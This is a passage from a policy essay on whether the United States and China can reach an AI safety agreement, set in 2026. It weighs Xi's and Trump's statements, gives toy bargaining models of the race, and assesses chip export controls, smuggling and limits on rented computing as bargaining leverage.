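Xi can say that humans should stay in control of AI without giving anything up. He would very likely say it even if he were not frightened of AI, because it reassures foreign customers and makes China look more responsible than the United States. Stalin approved a proposal for nuclear inspections in 1946 for much the same reason, while his scientists were building a bomb.

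Another speech by Xi about the risk of losing control of AI shouldn't change anyone's mind by much about whether he is seriously worried. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that he is. A worried leader would make such a speech 95 per cent of the time and an unworried one 80 per cent of the time. After hearing the speech, the observer should raise the estimate only to about 54 per cent.

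Hostile statements are no more reliable. A government that expects to negotiate has a reason to sound reluctant, and a foreign ministry spokesperson who attacks an American executive may be speaking mainly to people at home. Several Chinese agencies share responsibility for AI, so it can also be unclear whom an official is speaking for. Seth Center, who led the American side in the earlier talks, complained that China's "heavily 'scripted' approach" doesn't work for a subject this new.

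Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. Beijing could delay a popular Chinese model because of its safety results, or let foreign experts repeat the tests. The ban on an AI agent in government offices was a small step of this kind, but it was about leaked data and only restricted how state workers used a finished product. Neither Beijing nor Washington has publicly stopped a company from training a more capable model.

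### Trump's "globalist regulation" and his guardrails

On 19 November, the day he and Xi discussed "minimum guardrails", Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He also opposed anything that would control or stifle AI. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said people had to be very careful in managing its "bad elements", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

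These positions are compatible if the guardrails don't slow American companies down. Warning each other about accidents or working together against terrorists would manage some of the bad elements without an international body or a limit on training. A shared limit on training would count as stifling. On this reading, Trump has left room for narrow agreements but ruled out ambitious ones. He may not have thought it through that carefully, since he admitted that he and Xi hadn't defined the guardrails.

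The speech was still milder than what he had been saying in September, when he wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He also described a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, as quoted in The Tribune's *If they can't do it, step aside*. In the same week, Chinese state media attacked the proposed slowdown as an American plot against China.

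On 26 September, just after Xi's visit, Trump told reporters that he would rather not combine American AI efforts with China's because the United States was far ahead. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Trump regards a lead as a reason not to offer the kind of deal that Aschenbrenner wants the leading country to offer.

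Bessent, who runs the talks, also puts staying ahead of China first. He has said that nothing else would matter if China got ahead, and in September he wanted more freely downloadable American models to compete with Chinese ones. But he told reporters before Xi's visit that he was ready to discuss shared risks and "avoiding bifurcation of our two systems". He seems to regard talks as a useful supplement to winning, and the incident channel is broadly consistent with that view.

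Sacks's position is harder to follow. When Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown, he told them to go ahead with it, since their companies were at the frontier and needed nobody's permission. Within days he warned that China would race ahead if American companies paused. Perhaps he objects less to a slowdown the government doesn't impose, or expects a voluntary one to be brief. But China would gain as much time from a voluntary slowdown as from a compulsory one of the same length.

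### Americans who want an agreement

Most of the pressure on Trump to reach a deal comes from the companies that are racing. Altman told Fortune that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for an AI agreement. "I don't think this is hard," he said, and suggested that one page would do. Amodei told CBS that a speed limit would probably be very difficult to negotiate. One page would be enough for a promise like the one in Lima, but Amodei is surely closer to the truth about a speed limit, because the two governments would have to settle what to measure, who could inspect it and what would happen if one of them cheated.

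Elon Musk, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI lab, also supported Amodei's call. OpenAI's chief scientist advocated voluntary slowdowns until companies set shared safety standards. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, went much further, warning that the two companies were "gambling with our lives".

Their motives are mixed. Sacks thinks that the companies fear enormous lawsuits if their models enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers want reliable products anyway. He may be right, but fear of lawsuits can still slow a company down. Suspicion about motives matters more in Beijing, where officials have to decide whether the executives want a safer race or fewer competitors.

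Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants an agreement with China that includes international monitoring. Inspectors would check whether data centre owners are using their facilities to train models, according to CBS News' *Rep. Ro Khanna says "international agreement" on AI is needed with China*. His proposal is more demanding than anything the two governments have discussed, and it would need technology that engineers are still developing. A treaty could also require the support of 67 senators, and Khanna is a House member from the opposition party.

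The American public seems to favour regulation more than the White House does. In a Gallup survey in the spring of 2025, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. But the question didn't mention China. People who support rules at home might answer differently if asked whether to let China catch up or allow Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

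Trump might still make a deal on AI. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, April 2025) argued that he could be better placed to do so than most presidents, because he cares about transactions and has little interest in spreading liberal values. It cited his remark that AI could become "the rabbit that gets away" as a sign that he understood the danger of losing control. His talk of hoaxes since then has weakened the claim that he understands this danger. The claim that he is well placed to make a deal holds up fairly well, since he has met Xi three times this year and seems to enjoy the meetings.

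### Whose hope is in the way

The toy model of the race from earlier helps show how much American beliefs matter. If the prize is worth 100, the risk of catastrophe is one in five, and the American government thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, the two countries could reach a deal once China puts its own chance below 45 per cent.

If the American president saw no risk of catastrophe, while China still put it at one in five, racing would be worth 80 to the United States instead of 64. China would accept a deal that left it the remaining 20 only if it thought its own chance of winning was below 25 per cent. If the president were also 95 per cent sure of winning, China's estimate would have to fall to about 6 per cent.

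At 6 per cent, China would have to give up nearly all hope of dominance before any bargain was possible, as in the common summary of Aschenbrenner's argument. But the cause would be in Washington, where a president who thinks he is winning a safe race has almost nothing to gain from a treaty and so will accept only a surrender. If he came to share China's estimate of the danger, or became less sure of winning, the two countries could make a deal while China still hoped for dominance.

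Trump isn't quite this extreme, and the example leaves out other reasons for making a deal, such as the fear of sabotage. Still, "leading by a lot" overstates a lead of six or seven months. American overconfidence seems at least as large an obstacle to a treaty as Chinese ambition.

China's hopes for AI may even be making it more willing to talk. Hindustan Times notes that China has long resisted bilateral negotiations in areas where it thinks it is behind. An unnamed adviser to the Chinese government said that this year's impressive Chinese models might lead it to stop tying AI talks to the supply of chips. If so, Beijing is becoming more flexible because it is catching up. But this is one adviser's view, and it concerns only talks, which require little of China. The same confidence could easily make it less willing to accept limits on AI.

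Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the advisory firm DGA, believes Xi wants a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models. But he thinks an agreement is a long way off because the two governments haven't agreed on which models to test or what role the state should play. Those questions would remain even if neither country cared about AI dominance. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University, expected little beyond a statement of principles from the September summit and said anything more concrete might need "some accident or crisis".

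### Whether taking AI seriously makes governments race

Aschenbrenner's first premise is that governments will compete harder if they take the dangers of AI seriously. The history of American AI companies supports this. Fear of what others might do with powerful AI helped inspire the founding of OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and both companies then joined the race and sped it up.

Governments fit the premise less well. Trump takes AI's power seriously and is the leader most determined to race, but he has also been the most dismissive of the danger. When he refused in September to allow a slowdown, he called the fear that superintelligence could threaten human existence a hoax, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* (2026). By contrast, the executives who now say they are frightened are asking to slow down, though they haven't stopped training new models.

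Whether people favour limits on AI seems to depend on what they fear. Chen Yixin fears that American models could find weaknesses in China's computer systems and turn them into weapons. The natural response is to build better defences and better Chinese models, as Aschenbrenner more or less predicts. Xue Lan worries about models that improve themselves, a danger that calls for a limit and that a Chinese lead would not reduce. Amodei has both kinds of fear, so he wants to slow down and stay ahead of China.

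Beijing could still move towards the first kind of fear. Brundage and Werner thought in 2025 that the Communist Party did not yet see AI as a matter of survival. They warned that if American leaders gave it that impression, China might cut corners on safety, speed up plans to invade Taiwan, or build a data centre of 5 to 10 gigawatts much faster than the United States could. They therefore wanted Washington to make clear that it did not intend to use AI to undermine the party's rule. Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins gives the party the opposite impression.

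## Whether chip export controls bring China to the table

Export controls on AI chips are the main way Washington could build the lead that Aschenbrenner's argument requires, and they are also what Beijing has most often asked Washington to remove. The United States can use the controls to make Chinese AI fall further behind, which works only while they stay in place. It can also use them as leverage, but only if Chinese leaders believe that Washington would lift them after a deal and keep them without one. These uses conflict because every chip sold to China in exchange for a promise shrinks the US lead.

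In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, the Biden administration stopped sales of the best chips to China. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in Biden's White House, explained the decision in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* (2026). Officials expected AI to improve quickly as developers used more computing power, and the United States and its allies controlled the machines that make advanced chips. By his account, the aim was to keep as large a lead as possible, so Beijing could do nothing to earn relief from the controls.

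### The controls in December 2026

The H200 is the most powerful chip that Nvidia may sell to China, though Nvidia now makes more powerful ones. Trump agreed to these sales in December 2025, and the next month the Commerce Department began to consider applications case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), China can receive at most half as many chips as American customers do. An independent tester in the United States must check the chips, and any that pass through the country on their way to China face a 25 per cent tariff.

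By 11 May 2026 the department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. But in July an American official told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

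Beijing was partly responsible for the delay. In January, just as Washington cleared the H200 for sale, Chinese customs officers received instructions to block it, according to the newsletter AI Central. American rules required the chips to stay in China, but Beijing told companies to use them only in their overseas operations. Beijing relented slightly in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing was letting in a limited number of the chips but making ByteDance and Tencent keep most of their allowances outside the mainland.

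In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China. About 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, Financial Express reported. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping, without giving a reason. Bessent attributed this to a "paucity of orders" from China, The Straits Times reported. That can't be the whole explanation when so many chips were waiting to enter. Chinese companies seem more eager to buy the chips than their government is to let them.

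The day before Nvidia's announcement, Washington restricted the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Until then, as McGuire pointed out, DeepSeek could have trained a model entirely on Microsoft's or Amazon's computers without breaking American law. The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s or H200s. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later rents them to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

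If each of the 750 chips allowed under the limit does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as in the earlier example of a hidden cluster, together they would need about five months to train a model like DeepSeek-R1 and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese company could still rent enough for small experiments, but it would struggle to train a frontier model.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), reports that most chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, because US officials think smugglers use those countries. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt.

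### How much computing power China has

Hindustan Times gave no source for its estimate that China has a seventh of America's computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports nearly the same ratio, with about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 ending up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. These shares support the estimate but may not be its source, because Epoch published them a month after the article. Epoch's earlier survey of AI supercomputers implied a higher ratio of one fifth.

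All of these figures are uncertain because smuggled sales go unreported. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, but the true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is roughly a third of the country's total, which implies that China had about 2 million H100 equivalents. The H200 has about the same raw speed as the H100, so the sales that Washington had approved by May would have increased China's total by more than 40 per cent. The 3.4 million that the companies asked for would have nearly tripled it.

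Chinese companies also rent computing remotely. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that, before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, projected that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If the share were a quarter, losing all remote access would leave Chinese companies with three quarters of their AI computing.

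China's chipmakers are far from being able to replace the foreign chips that export controls block. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. McGuire says Huawei's best chip is about five times worse than Nvidia's and, by Huawei's own plans, will be 17 times worse in two years. Huawei may well make more chips each year and still fall further behind, because the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, by Epoch's estimate.

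Despite this shortage, Chinese models are only months behind. McGuire argues that the controls hurt more as models grow. He thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China may not have enough chips at home to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. If he is right, the controls could eventually produce something close to the two-year lead Aschenbrenner wanted, but they didn't in their first four years.

### How leverage wears away

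The controls give Washington leverage only to the extent that China is better off with American permission to buy chips than without it. Chinese companies have found several ways to narrow that difference.

China's most lasting response is to replace American chips. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Chip War With China Is Failing* argues that restrictions encourage China to build whatever the United States withholds, though it accepts that they delayed China's access to the most advanced manufacturing by several years. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, attributes the shift to Beijing's own strategy and thinks Beijing wants Chinese companies to abandon American technology as soon as possible. The events of January 2026 fit CNAS's explanation better. Washington loosened the controls, but Beijing blocked the chips, while Shanghai and other cities required state-owned data centres to buy more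 than half of their chips from Chinese suppliers.

A threat to withhold Nvidia's H200 chip has little force against Beijing, which is already keeping it from Chinese companies. Beijing might respond differently to an offer of Nvidia's newest chips, or it might be holding back the H200 partly to get a better offer.

Smuggling weakens leverage more directly, because China has less reason to make concessions for chips it can get anyway. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, claimed in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. Even if they did, some may have rented the chips legally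 abroad.

Copying from American models gives a Chinese company some of the benefit of computing power it doesn't have. McGuire notes that copying helps with only part of the training and doesn't supply the chips needed to run a model for millions of customers. Alibaba would therefore still want American chips even if copying kept its models close to the frontier.

Rented computing was probably the best leverage the United States had. It can't take back a chip that has reached Shenzhen, but an American cloud company can disconnect a customer in an afternoon. When McGuire made this point, his host, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, doubted that the company would know whom to disconnect, since a Chinese developer could hide behind a front account. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs checks on customers' identities to enforce its own policies. Cloud companies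 are expected to make those checks under the November rule, so American officials may soon know much more about who is renting what.

Renting also kept Chinese companies dependent. Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column, defends the old policy, arguing that it took business away from Chinese chip factories and might have let Americans inspect the data passing through. The new rule may end that advantage, because companies that have lost their supply once will be slower to rely on it again. Alibaba, for example, rented chips from Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the smuggling allegations that preceded the rule.

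Losing access to chips may hurt China in the meantime. Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution* reports that an index of Chinese technology shares in Hong Kong fell 13 per cent in two weeks. But AI and chip shares were falling worldwide at the time, so the export rule explains only some of the drop.

### Whether to tighten, trade or keep chips out of it

Amodei wants tighter chip export controls, and in November Washington adopted one of the measures he had asked for by restricting remote access. Supporters of his position can cite DeepSeek's founder, who, according to CNAS, has said that the chip controls were his company's biggest constraint.

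The main argument against tightening chip controls is that China may have time to build its own supply. When Trump allowed H200 sales to China, Biden's former national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States was "literally handing away our advantage". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* replied that controls also make American companies lose their place in the world market and have often backfired. As the title suggests, a lot depends on how soon superintelligence might arrive. If it is two years away, Huawei has no time to catch up, and the case for denying China chips looks strong. If it is 15 years away, China will probably have built its own supply, and the controls will have given it a reason to do so faster.

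Mallaby supported the controls at first. After a visit to China, he argued in a New York Times op-ed that they had failed and that Washington and Beijing should strike an agreement on AI safety, as Washington and Moscow did on nuclear weapons, according to The Wire China. On the podcast, he told McGuire that in 2022 Washington had to choose between trying to keep powerful AI from China and recruiting China to help keep it from terrorists and rogue states. By making China the enemy, he said, Washington gave up the second option. The bargain Mallaby has in mind would presumably include relief from the controls, since he thinks they are the obstacle.

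McGuire replied that the Biden administration had considered joint control and rejected it. Officials thought China wouldn't cooperate in good faith, because it regards arms control as a tactic the Americans used to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War. He still thinks limited cooperation is possible. Washington and Moscow quietly worked together on locks that stop a thief from setting off a nuclear weapon, and he hopes for something similar with China on AI.

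McGuire's account of how Beijing sees arms control, if correct, also counts against Aschenbrenner. A Chinese leader who believes strong countries use arms control to keep weak ones down would be more suspicious of an American offer after China had fallen further behind.

Singer wants to keep chips out of the safety talks altogether. He believes the Chinese delegates went to Geneva in 2024 to get the export controls lifted. If so, the controls may have helped bring China to the talks, but to discuss the controls themselves. The Americans wanted to discuss extreme risks and did not intend to trade the controls away.

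Bishop would also leave the technology competition out of his proposed dialogue, and says neither side should have to compromise its legitimate security or economic interests to take part. Leaving it out avoids a repeat of Geneva only if Beijing agrees to stop raising it. Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, a blog post, says that Beijing still wanted looser controls before the September summit, especially on high-bandwidth memory. That request makes sense given Epoch's forecast for Huawei. It would also be an unusually damaging concession for Washington, because memory would help Huawei replace Nvidia, whereas an H200 leaves China dependent on the next American chip.

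The toy race from earlier gives a rough idea of how much safety the United States would need in return for its chips. In one version, the United States put its chance of winning at 80 per cent and the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent, which made racing worth 64 points. Suppose that selling more chips to China would lower the American chance of winning to 70 per cent. China's promise in return would then have to cut the risk of catastrophe to about 8.6 per cent to make up for the loss. Comparing notes on testing would hardly reduce the risk that much. But if the American government rated catastrophe 100 points worse than losing the race, a cut to about 15 per cent would be enough.

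Singer's advice therefore looks right if China offers only vague promises, but it is harder to defend if China offers something that would greatly reduce the danger, such as a limit on training that inspectors could check. To get such an agreement, the United States would probably have to offer China something valuable, and chips are an obvious candidate.

A deal would also have to allow for the risk that Beijing could drop a safety promise the day after receiving chips, which Washington can't take back. Selling in small batches would help. If the total computing power of chips sold worldwide keeps growing 2.5-fold each year, a batch equal to 10 per cent of this year's sales would equal only 4 per cent of next year's. China would therefore have to keep its side of the deal to go on receiving useful amounts.

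Congress could make it harder for a president to bargain with export controls. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export control bills, according to Chatham House. If lawmakers write the controls into statute, a president will need their permission to trade them away, and Chinese negotiators will be aware of that limit.

### What happened after earlier changes

Research on economic sanctions offers modest support for using the controls as leverage. In the 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged about a third of the cases they studied to be at least partly successful, rising to about half when the country imposing sanctions wanted only a modest change in policy. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape rechecked the 40 successes in an earlier edition of their book and accepted only five. He rejected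 most of the others because force had settled the matter or the target hadn't really conceded.

Daniel Drezner argued in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) that rivals who expect more conflicts make fewer concessions, because giving way now would weaken them in the next dispute. An ally has less to fear from giving way, which may be why South Korea gave in to American pressure over its nuclear programme. By this reasoning China, as an American rival, would concede little in exchange for chips, especially on anything that affected its military position.

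The chip controls are also an odd kind of sanction, because Washington hasn't attached any demand for Beijing to meet.

There is one clear case of the two governments trading concessions on export restrictions. In September 2025, the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. China responded in October with sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. By the end of the month, Trump and Xi had agreed to suspend both measures for a year, which showed that China has leverage of its own. Each side could easily see whether the other was complying, and could bring back its own restrictions if it wasn't. Without good inspections, a promise about AI safety would have neither advantage.

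The record on AI talks is much less clear.

| What Washington did | What happened to AI talks | How else China responded |
|---|---|---|
| Tightened its chip limits in October 2023 | Xi agreed to talks the next month, and experts met once, in May 2024 | Set up a 344 billion yuan chip fund in May 2024 |
| Restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024 | No official AI talks in 2025 | Banned exports of gallium and some other minerals to the United States |
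| Blocked Nvidia's weaker H20 chip in April 2025, then allowed it again in July | Still none | Discouraged companies from buying it |
| Allowed the H200 from December 2025 | The presidents agreed to a dialogue in May 2026 | Blocked most H200 imports and favoured Chinese chips |
| Restricted rented computing in November 2026 | Xi met Trump as planned three days later | Too early to tell |

China agreed to talks after the controls tightened and again after they loosened, and it backed its own chipmakers both times. Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen after the 2026 tightening, and according to Bessent, they also reached their understanding on military AI there.

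The controls may still affect China's willingness to talk. Five episodes are too few to separate their effect from that of everything else that changed, including the American president, the trade war and the quality of Chinese models. The lack of talks in 2025 may have had more to do with Washington's priorities than Beijing's. Nobody knows whether China would have gone to Geneva without controls to complain about.

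Washington never offered to trade chips for safety, so none of the episodes tested such a trade. They also did not test Aschenbrenner's prediction, because the controls had never left China without hope of catching up.

Washington could use the November rule to run a small test. American officials will review applications for rented computing case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and existing data centres must have their licences by 17 February 2027. Washington could license a fixed amount of computing for a Chinese developer that lets outside experts repeat its safety tests, and withdraw the licence if the developer stops allowing this. Bessent is well placed to suggest this because he runs the talks with China and his department directed the writing of the rule. So far he has described the rule only as a way to close a gap in the controls.
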